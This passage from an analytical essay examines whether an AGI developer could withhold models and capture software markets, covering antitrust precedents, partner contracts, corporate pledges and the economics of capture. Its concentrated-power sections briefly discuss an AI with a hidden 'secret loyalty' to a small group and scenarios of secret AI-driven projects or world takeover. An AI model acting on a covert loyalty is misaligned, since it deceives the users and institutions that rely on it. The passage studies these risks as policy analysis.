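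A company that has never had access faces a harder test. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The court said the larger publisher could refuse unless three things were true: the network was indispensable, the refusal would eliminate all competition from the smaller paper, and the larger publisher had no objective reason to refuse. The smaller publisher could still sell through the post, shops and kiosks, so the network wasn't indispensable.

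Microsoft failed a similar test in 2007. It had withheld information that other companies' server software needed to work smoothly with Windows. The EU's General Court agreed with the European Commission that the information was indispensable, and that the refusal threatened to eliminate effective competition and kept better products from reaching customers.

The 2025 *Android Auto* judgment made it easier to get access to platforms. Android Auto shows phone apps on a car's screen, and Google had refused to make it work with Enel X's app for finding charging stations. The EU's highest court ruled that the refusal could be illegal even if the app could survive without Android Auto. The *Bronner* rule protects only what a company builds solely for its own use, and Google had built Android Auto for outside apps as well. Google could still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security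 or be technically impossible, and it could charge a reasonable fee.

The EU also has the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law with rules for very large platforms. Its list of covered services includes search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not AI models. The Commission could perhaps treat ChatGPT as a search engine. Websites could then demand fair treatment in its answers, but Harvey, the legal-software company, probably couldn't demand OpenAI's best model.

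### How the cases apply to AI developers

This table assumes that the developer has enough market power for the law to apply.

| What the developer does | Legal risk in the United States | Legal risk in the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Closes an existing API | Moderate, because of *Aspen Skiing* | High, because of *Commercial Solvents* and *Android Auto* |
| Never releases a new model | Very low, because of *Trinko* | Low if the model is only for internal use, because of *Bronner* |
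| Gives its own product better access | Low, since the complaint in *Trinko* was similar | Fairly high |

Closing an API is legally riskier than never releasing a model because past sales show that the developer could supply the model and profit from it. A judge could also order the developer to sell at its previous list prices. If the developer had never sold the model, the judge would have to invent the price, the service terms and the safeguards against misuse.

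A developer short of compute would still have a good defence in an American court. If an hour of chip time earns $3 from the API and $5 in research, closing the API makes business sense even if it harms no competitor. The defence would be much weaker if the developer turned away a customer who offered $6.

A developer can also keep selling today's models and never release the next one, which avoids closing any existing service. If Anthropic did this, its API business might shrink to very little within a year or two, because newer models bring in most of its revenue. Developers routinely retire old models anyway. American law therefore gives a developer that wants to withhold AGI a reason to do so from the first day.

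That approach is less safe in Europe. An application company could argue that the API is a platform built for other companies to use, like Android Auto, and that the newest model is part of it. The developer would reply that each model is a separate product. No court has decided which view is right for AI models.

Europe is also stricter about companies favouring their own products. In 2024 the EU's highest court upheld a €2.4 billion fine on Google for placing its own shopping service above competing ones in search results, and it didn't require the *Bronner* conditions to be met. An AI developer that gave its own coding tool faster replies than competing tools might face a similar case.

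All of this concerns a developer acting alone. If several developers agreed to stop selling their best models so that each could take over some markets, they would probably break separate laws against collusion, which don't require proof that any of them had a monopoly.

### Whether a court would act in time

Disputes over access have usually taken far longer than any AI developer's lead has lasted.

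| Dispute | Start | Final ruling | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Aspen Skiing* | Joint ticket ends, 1978 | 1985 | About 7 years |
| *Microsoft* in the EU | Complaint, December 1998 | September 2007 | Nearly 9 years |
| Google's shopping service | Investigation opens, November 2010 | September 2024 | Nearly 14 years |
| *Android Auto* | Enel X's request, September 2018 | February 2025 | About 6.5 years |

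Regulators can also wait too long to sue. In 2013 Facebook cut off competing apps, including the video app Vine, from its API. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law in the United States, sued Facebook in December 2020. The judge ruled that Facebook was generally free to refuse access to competitors. He added that some of the cut-offs might have been illegal, but they were too old for the court to order a remedy.

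Temporary orders are much faster. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business API to bar general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, that compete with its own. Existing chatbots could stay until 15 January 2026. In December, before they lost access, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the change. The European Commission opened its own case that month and in February said it intended to issue a temporary order too.

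A regulator could do the same if an AI developer announced it was closing its API. This would be harder with an unreleased model, because the regulator would have to order the developer to start selling a product rather than continue selling one.

The threat of damages might also deter a developer from closing its API. American courts award winning antitrust plaintiffs three times their losses. Suppose closing an API earns a developer an extra $5 billion and costs application companies $2 billion. The developer would owe $6 billion if it lost in court, so closing the API would still be profitable on average unless its chance of losing was above 83%. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be nearly $7 billion for Anthropic if its revenue stayed at the third-quarter pace for a year.

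### The neutral inference proposal

Besanson and Marcelo Celani, both at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires, propose a quicker route, which they call neutral inference. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests.

Regulators would apply the rule only to a developer whose model many products depend on and can't easily replace. The model must have stayed ahead of close substitutes for some time, and the developer must sell major products that compete with its API customers. It would then have three duties:

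- Give comparable outside products the same quality of service as its own, after allowing for real differences in cost and risk.
- Keep records that auditors can check of how its models choose between outside services, such as which hotel site an assistant sends a traveller to.
- Offer comparable buyers the same terms and settle disputes quickly.

Auditors would compare requests from the developer's own products with requests of the same kind from competing products, in the same region and price tier. They would look mainly at the slowest replies and at how often the developer turns requests away. A gap above about 15% that lasts through a seven-day window would need a documented reason. If 95% of requests from the developer's own coding tool finished within 4 seconds, and 95% of a competing tool's finished within 5, the gap would be 25%. Regulators could order temporary fixes and base penalties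 on the developer's inference revenue.

The proposal makes sense for hidden favouritism, which is hard to challenge any other way. Besanson and Celani expect American judges to resist such a rule, but they think European law would suit it better.

An exception for safety is harder to design. A developer may have good reason to let its own code scanner use a hacking skill that it blocks for most outsiders, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The proposal permits differences based on risk, but someone must decide whether the risk is real. A broad exception could let a developer withhold almost any model, while a regulator applying a narrow one might force it to sell a model that helps criminals break into hospitals.

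Equal access could also reduce investment, which was one of the Supreme Court's worries in *Trinko*. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train, and the developer expects to earn $12 billion if its own products get the model six months early. If it would earn only $9 billion without that head start, it wouldn't train the model under an equal-access rule. If it would earn $11 billion, it would still train the model, and application companies might invest more because they could count on access. Nobody knows which figure is more realistic, but buyers would still pay for access under the rule, so the developer wouldn't lose all its expected earnings.

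For AGI, the most serious problem with Besanson and Celani's rule against discrimination is that a developer could avoid it by having no outside customers. The rule might cover a developer that sells an old model while running its own tool on a new one, because they count unequal access to model versions as discrimination. But if the developer closed the API entirely, auditors would have no outside buyers to compare with its own products. A strict version of the rule could make closing the API more attractive unless it also required the developer to keep selling access.

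### Inquiries so far

Competition authorities have mostly looked at the deals between AI developers and cloud providers. The FTC studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In January 2025 its staff warned that such deals could make it harder for AI developers to switch clouds and could give cloud providers sensitive information about the developers. Britain's competition authority examined the same three partnerships and decided that none qualified for a full merger investigation. Anthropic tells investors that its ties to the cloud providers have drawn antitrust scrutiny and could draw more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

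As far as public reports show, no authority had opened a competition case by early December 2026 over how OpenAI or Anthropic treats the application companies that buy its models.

The FTC's 2026 investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI concerns the dangers that AI might pose to consumers, an FTC official said, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In October the agency demanded documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports. The European Commission has also sent both companies questions about incidents that their AI agents caused, under the AI Act, the EU's law on AI safety, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. These inquiries could lead to tighter limits on releasing models,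 but they give application companies no right to buy access to one.

### What OpenAI's contract with Microsoft says about AGI

A business partner can enforce a contract without proving that anyone has a monopoly. Microsoft has the strongest published rights. Under terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032. OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider, though its products normally launch first on Microsoft's cloud, Azure.

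Whether OpenAI had built AGI used to matter a great deal to its partnership with Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) begins in 2019, when OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". A later agreement reportedly defined AGI as systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI (Microsoft, 2025). The April 2026 terms removed most of the effects that the panel's decision would have had.

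| Microsoft's right or payment | Effect of confirmed AGI under the October 2025 terms | Position since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Lasts through 2032 but stops being exclusive | Lasts through 2032 and is already non-exclusive |
| Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's API | Ends | Already gone |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Agreement ends | Continues through 2030, up to a cap |
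| Access to secret research methods | Ends | OpenAI is winding down the transfers |

On the published terms, a declaration of AGI would change nothing. But the companies haven't published the full contract, and their announcements don't mention AGI. The announcements say only that the revenue payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from this that the AGI clause no longer applies. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) also reports that the companies scrapped it. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper that Microsoft gave up exclusivity "in return for certainty".

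Microsoft's licence makes it harder for OpenAI to take over software markets alone. If OpenAI sold a spreadsheet program that ran on AGI, Microsoft could probably put the same model into Excel. Microsoft might also resell the model to application companies that OpenAI had refused, though those companies couldn't force it to.

Microsoft may have no right to an AGI that never leaves OpenAI's research department. The October 2025 terms counted models meant only for internal use as research, and OpenAI now says it will share frontier research only where Microsoft needs it to sell products. Microsoft would have a much better claim once OpenAI sold products that ran on the model.

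The revenue payments to Microsoft give OpenAI little reason to favor selling either API access or its own software. According to The Irish Times, Microsoft gets 20% of OpenAI's product revenue, including from sales on other clouds, so it would take the same share from payroll software as from API tokens.

### What Anthropic owes its cloud partners

Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude, but Anthropic hasn't made clear what rights they have to future models. Anthropic published 33 exhibits with its stock-market filing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists financing agreements, a chip lease and two office leases among them, but no contract for cloud resale. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements. So outsiders can't tell whether Amazon could insist on getting the next model or only demand notice before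 Anthropic withdrew current ones.

Anthropic's financing terms may matter more. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. The targets are secret, but Anthropic would probably miss them if it closed its API. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon has committed up to another $15 billion, also with conditions. Both companies could therefore put financial pressure on Anthropic to keep selling access, even if their resale contracts gave them no right to a new model.

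### What the companies have promised

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promises to use any influence over how AGI is deployed for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". Taking over software markets in many sectors might well break that promise. But the Charter includes no promise to sell access, and OpenAI could argue that cheap, excellent software benefits everyone.

Customers can't sue OpenAI over its Charter, but OpenAI's non-profit foundation can replace the directors of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, can also enforce the conditions they negotiated when OpenAI restructured in 2025. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it for $150 billion, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose, and lost.

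OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors can't consider profit alone. Anthropic states in its filing that its public purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors could defend withholding AGI as responsible about as easily as selling it.

Under Delaware law, customers can't sue over that decision even if it ruins them. Shareholders can sue if together they own at least 2% of the company or, once it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million. $2 million would buy about 24,100 Anthropic shares at the $83 that banks paid in November. The shareholders would probably lose if the directors had informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and reached a decision that a sensible person could support. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board could replace the directors, but Mowshowitz notes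 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The windfall clause would bind a company more tightly. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as a contract in which an AI developer agrees in advance to give away part of any enormous profit. Suppose a developer agrees to give 1% of yearly profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of profit above that. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so a developer that made $2 trillion in a year would owe about $11 billion at the 1% rate and $160 billion at the 20% rate.

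A charity or fund named in such a contract could sue for the money if the drafters gave it that right. No leading developer is known to have signed one. The clause would apply to profit from either selling access or taking over software markets, so it would spread the gains from a takeover but do little to prevent one.

Sam Altman's July 2026 statement that he wants to put the best AI "in everyone's hands" is much looser. According to Big Technology, he called concentrated power over AI "a terrifying thing" in the same interview. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that he repeated the worry in August. He didn't promise to keep the API open either time. OpenAI could put AGI in everyone's hands through ChatGPT while refusing to sell it to any application company.

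A customer would struggle to enforce the statement because it names no model, price or date. Investors could sue if Altman had misled them about his plans, but not simply because he later changed his mind. OpenAI has put off its stock-market listing until next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, so it has no public shareholders yet to bring such a case.

At an investors' event in June 2026, Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of health care, was asked why customers should trust Anthropic not to steal their business. He called the question fair and answered that Claude Code hadn't killed the coding tools Cursor or Replit. He said Anthropic was not trying to be "market replacers", according to Semafor.

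He was right that Cursor had survived. But he was describing Anthropic's intentions at the time, and nobody could sue Anthropic if its plans changed. A hospital-software company that depends on Claude would do better to negotiate its own contract. It could ask for a year's notice before Anthropic closes the API and the right to buy any model Anthropic uses in a competing product. Anthropic might refuse or charge a lot for those terms, but if it agreed, the hospital-software company could enforce them itself.

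## Arguments for and against fast, broad capture

Even if no court or contract stopped it, a developer with AGI would have to decide how many software markets to enter and how quickly. The full prediction holds only if it enters many, and it might have only months to do so, because recent leads over rivals have been short.

### The case for speed

Suppose again that a developer has an eight-month lead, needs two months to build each product, and wins half of the one-year contracts that come up for renewal. If it starts on ten equal markets on the first day, it has six months to sell in each and wins a quarter of every market, which adds up to 2.5 whole markets. If it instead starts on one new market each month, only six products go on sale before the lead ends, and the sixth is on sale for one month of it. The developer's combined share is then less than 0.9 of one market.

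Switching costs can outlast a lead, so the faster developer might keep most of the difference for years, unless AGI made switching easy.

Profits from early markets can also fund entry into later ones. Suppose the developer invests $10 billion in its first market and reinvests everything it earns. After seven doublings, its capital is $1.28 trillion, close to what the world spends on software in a year. This takes seven years if its capital doubles every year, and three and a half if it quadruples every year.

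Both periods are far longer than recent leads. In eight months, $10 billion grows to about $16 billion at the slower rate and $25 billion at the faster one. A developer that wants to move faster therefore has to spend investors' money. It would need less than two and a half doublings to reach $1.28 trillion if it started with the roughly $250 billion Anthropic had after its listing, though Anthropic will owe much of that money to chip suppliers.

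The seven doublings also require the last market to be as profitable as the first, but a sensible developer would enter the most profitable markets first. If its annual return falls steadily from 100% in the first year to 20% in the fifth, $10 billion grows to about $97 billion in five years, compared with $320 billion if it doubled every year.

Anthropic's returns are far below that. It lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Mowshowitz attributes the loss to revaluing notes as the company's share price rose, and puts its cash flow over the same period at plus $3.9 billion. That is about 6% a year on the $131 billion it had on hand, a rate at which money takes 12 years to double. But Anthropic could earn more now if it did less research, and an AGI might be far more profitable than Claude.

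Returns might also rise as a developer grows. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, examines this idea for whole economies. After AGI, a country could spend its output on more chips and robots, which would produce more output. Bigger economies would then grow faster. The paper's equation for output is Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output, t is time and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth.

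If k is 0.1, an economy that starts at 2 initially grows at 20% a year, and one that starts at 1 grows at 10%. After four years they reach 10 and about 1.7, so the larger one is six times the size of the smaller. If both had grown at the same rate, it would still be twice the size. If a software company grew this way, a small early advantage could decide who won. But Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

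Forethought also considers it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would need a monopoly on frontier AI and then more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of it. If the company started with $1 trillion and had nine months before its monopoly ended, its capital would have to double about every month to exceed that amount. Nine doublings would bring it to $512 trillion.

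Forethought initially estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI, but later considered faster growth more plausible once AI had improved itself for a while. Software needs far fewer factories, so a developer could take over many software markets without coming close to outgrowing the world.

Forethought's main reason for doubt is that rivals can distil a model or take apart a robot instead of repeating the research. A company could block this copying more easily than a country could, because it can turn down a sale that helps a rival, whereas a country's businesses compete to make such sales. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* adds that spying and leaks happen at human speed. If AI made a year's progress in a month, a stolen design might be out of date before anyone could use it.

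### The case for a few quiet entries

A fast takeover would alarm customers, regulators and governments while the developer still needed them. API customers in markets the developer hadn't entered yet could easily conclude that they were next. Anthropic, whose costs are largely fixed, warns that slow growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit. It also says that changing attitudes to data centres could affect its supply of electricity and water. Officials who disliked the takeover might be able to slow it by delaying a power connection, without bringing an antitrust case.

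Suppose the API earns $10 billion a year. The developer can quietly enter two markets that add $4 billion, for a total of $14 billion. Or it can enter twenty, which drives away its API customers but earns $30 billion if the plan works and $2 billion if it fails. Entering twenty earns more on average only if the chance of success is above 43%.

The quiet developer can also enter two more markets the next year, so the fast plan needs better odds than that. This advantage is small if the developer's lead is about to end, because the next year's markets will be much harder to win.

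Entering many markets also leaves less compute for each one. In the earlier compute example with R at 16, the developer's own products got about 9 of its 100 blocks. Suppose each new market takes up two blocks, for support and for connecting customers' systems, before it earns anything. After that, y more blocks there earn 6√y million dollars.

| Markets entered | Blocks left to earn money in each | Total earned |
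|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | $15.9 million |
| 2 | 2.5 | $19.0 million |
| 3 | 1 | $18.0 million |
| 4 | 0.25 | $12.0 million |

Entering two markets is better than entering one because the developer can serve the best-paying customers in each. By the fourth market, most of the compute goes to entering markets. But with 90 blocks of compute, the best number of markets rises to about 22, so this is an argument against broad entry only while chips are scarce.

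Senior managers' time would also limit how many markets the company could take over at once. AGI could run much of the daily business in twenty markets, but if a hospital's software failed in the same week that a bank complained about its payments program, both customers would probably want to speak to a senior person at the company.

Trading, Abramovitch's main example of in-house use, looks like the best market to enter quietly. A trading firm has no software customers to alarm, and few application companies would see it as a threat. But Anthropic couldn't keep its trading quiet for long, since a listed company has to publish accounts and billions in trading profits would show up in them.

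The best argument against going slowly is that a rival might move faster. If OpenAI and Google both had AGI and Google was about to enter twenty markets, OpenAI could lose those markets by waiting. But if both hurried, they would compete for the same customers, and neither would be likely to dominate.

### What users would gain

Users could benefit from a takeover even if one company ended up with the whole market. Economists measure users' gain, or consumer surplus, as the difference between the most each buyer would pay and the price, summed across buyers. With the demand curve from the translator example, P = 1 − Q, consumer surplus is (1 − P)²/2.

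Suppose a program used to cost 0.8 per user to make and support, and competition kept its price at 0.8. AGI cuts that cost to zero.

| Who supplies the program | Price | Users' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Competing companies without AGI | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| The AGI developer alone | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Ten companies that pay the developer 0.5 per unit | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Ten companies with equally cheap software and no charge per unit | 0.09 | 0.41 |

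Users are about six times better off after the takeover than before, but they get only 30% of what they would get if ten sellers offered equally cheap software. The developer earns 0.25, twice what its users gain.

An open API doesn't guarantee users the 0.41 in the last row. They get that much only if access is cheap or comes at a flat fee, which probably requires competing developers or a rule about prices. If the developer has no rival and charges 0.5 per unit, users do slightly worse than under a takeover, because the ten companies add a markup. Better outside programs can also help users. In the earlier example with many companies selling better translators, users gain 0.18 even though they pay 0.6.

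Forethought gives a similar example outside software. American AI might teach workers in a German factory how to build new kinds of robots. If only one American company sold such AI, it could charge enough to keep most of the gain, but if several sold it, the factory might keep most of it.

Users could also lose from a takeover if the old software was already cheap. Competing companies with a cost of 0.3 would have given users a gain of 0.245. The developer would have to charge 0.3 or less until those companies closed. It could then raise its price to 0.5, and users' gain would fall to 0.125. The threat of the companies returning would hold the price down, but they may have sold their offices and lost their programmers by then.

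These figures leave out people who lose their jobs when application companies close. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic, in its filing, expects AI to cause more economic disruption than earlier technologies did, and that the company has set aside $200 million (about one day of its third-quarter revenue) to study the disruption with governments.

### Fewer hands on a dangerous model

A developer that kept AGI to itself and sold only finished software would give criminals fewer chances to misuse the model. If it dominated its markets, it might also be able to be more cautious. Anthropic tells investors in a filing that its safety measures could slow it down compared with rivals that don't adopt similar ones, according to TechCentral.ie. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow its research alone and wants the whole industry to slow down together. Without close rivals,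 a developer could spend three more months on testing and lose few customers, while revenue from its payroll and hospital software covered its costs.

But the developer would get this room only if its rivals fell behind. If OpenAI refused to sell its AGI, Google would still try to build one, perhaps with more urgency. A developer rushing to win ten markets before its lead ran out would also have good reason to skip those three months of testing.

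Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares several competing projects with a single merged one. A merger would remove the race among Western companies, but also some useful competition, since rivals have reasons to look for faults in each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. China might respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the merged project's model.

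Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that merging would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power. It thinks governments could limit the worst effects of racing between several companies, but accepts that it could be wrong because such a new field is difficult to regulate well. One developer taking over software markets differs from an official merger, and may be worse in one respect, because nobody would have designed checks on it beforehand.

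Restricting access to a model also doesn't necessarily keep it secure. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) points out that a foreign government that wants the most advanced AI has to steal it before release. Keeping a model internal for longer gives thieves more time to take it while it is still ahead. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Security also costs money and slows research, so a company that fears losing a race may well invest too little in it.

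Delaney and Acharya still see an advantage in some delay because it gives security firms time to fix flaws, as later happened with Mythos Preview. That is a good reason to restrict a model for some months, but not to keep it from application companies for years.

### Concentrated power

If one company made the software for most hospitals, banks and government offices, a few people would have great influence over those institutions. At Anthropic, those people would mainly be the seven co-founders, who hold a narrow majority of the votes on most matters, and the trustees who choose most of the board. The trustees are meant to be experts with no financial interest in the company. This arrangement might be a good way to run a software company, but nobody has tried it on a company with the power of a government.

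Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which AGI improves itself so quickly that whoever built it can effectively run the world. Forethought thinks a private company is less likely to gain that much power than a project run by one or more governments, because the company's own government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take control of it.

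The prospect of government intervention is a good reason to doubt that a software monopoly would become a dictatorship, but intervention could concentrate power further. Forethought expects that a government that stepped in would end up with its own AGI project, set up hastily and without other countries. The same officials would then control both the army and the best AI.

A government might also step in too late. Forethought describes a company that lobbies hard and tries to make the government over-reliant on its services. If the tax office, the courts and the army's hospitals all ran on one developer's software, ministers would hesitate to shut it down.

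A less visible danger is an AI with a secret loyalty, which serves a small group while appearing to serve everyone. Competitors have the skill and motive to expose such an AI. With a single supplier, far fewer independent people could find the loyalty, and it could be present in every hospital and bank that used the supplier's software.

Forethought suggests rules that would limit a leader's power without stopping its research. The leader would have to sell cheap API access to models nearly as good as its best. It would also have to sell other AI developers the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods). Application companies could then keep competing even without the best model.

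The objection is that a model that is nearly as good may not be good enough. A payroll company could probably manage with one, but a trading firm could lose money to a developer whose private model was only slightly better. Selling weights also means more companies have to protect them from theft. The more powerful the leader becomes, the harder it is to make it obey the rules, which is why Forethought considers competition a more reliable safeguard.

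### Progress that outsiders can't check

Customers and governments can respond to a takeover only if they know how capable the developer's internal models are. For example, a hospital-software company deciding whether to sign a three-year contract with the developer would want to know whether it is two months or two years ahead of its rivals.

In August 2025 Delaney and Acharya warned that the most capable systems could become invisible to the public and to policymakers. Their example was an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in a mathematics competition but wouldn't be released for months. Yeni Şafak reported that by November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers. Other mathematicians can check a proof without using the model that wrote it, but they can't tell from it how much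 the model speeds up Anthropic's own research.

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton uses a chart by METR to estimate the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models. The estimated gap averaged about 5 points on an index called AECI from late February to late September 2026. If the scale matches Epoch AI's index, that is a bit more than half the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The chart also shows that an outside group can measure internal models when a developer cooperates.

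A developer could try to hide much more. Forum writers have described how a small team might secretly direct thousands of AI workers. Those workers can't talk about the project outside work, and the company can read all their messages or erase their memories. A human employee who raised the alarm might sound like one more person exaggerating what AI can do. By one rough estimate, such a project would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, which the proceeds of Anthropic's listing alone could cover.

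Total secrecy still seems unlikely. Data centres are visible from space, foreign spies would be looking, and the developer might need customers' use of its models to improve them. Critics on the forums add that only the largest companies could attempt this, so inspectors would know where to look. A listed company would struggle to explain to shareholders why its research spending had jumped while its sales had not. Hiding the quality of one model from application companies for six months would be much easier, and might be enough to win some markets.

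Delaney and Acharya want the US government to require developers to report on their most capable internal models and how they use them, and to test those models earlier. Officials would then learn about a coming takeover without criminals getting access to the model. Application companies might learn little, though, because the developer would want the reports kept secret from its rivals.

Two writers go further and want to tie research to public release. Brinton would let developers use only publicly released models for their AI research. Dario Amodei has proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a developer may use a new model to help build a better one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, responds that the developer should first have to make the model publicly available for at least 90 days. He thinks this would also help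 researchers find and fix the model's faults.

Either rule would remove one of the main reasons to withhold a model, because a developer that kept its AGI private couldn't use it to build the next one. Rivals would have more time to catch up. But if the rules covered only AI research, the developer could still use the private model to write and sell payroll programs.

One objection is that some models are too dangerous to release. The developer would have to keep such a model out of its research until it had better safeguards, which supporters of a slower pace would welcome. But it would also be under pressure to declare the safeguards good enough, because every month of delay would hold back both its research and its sales.
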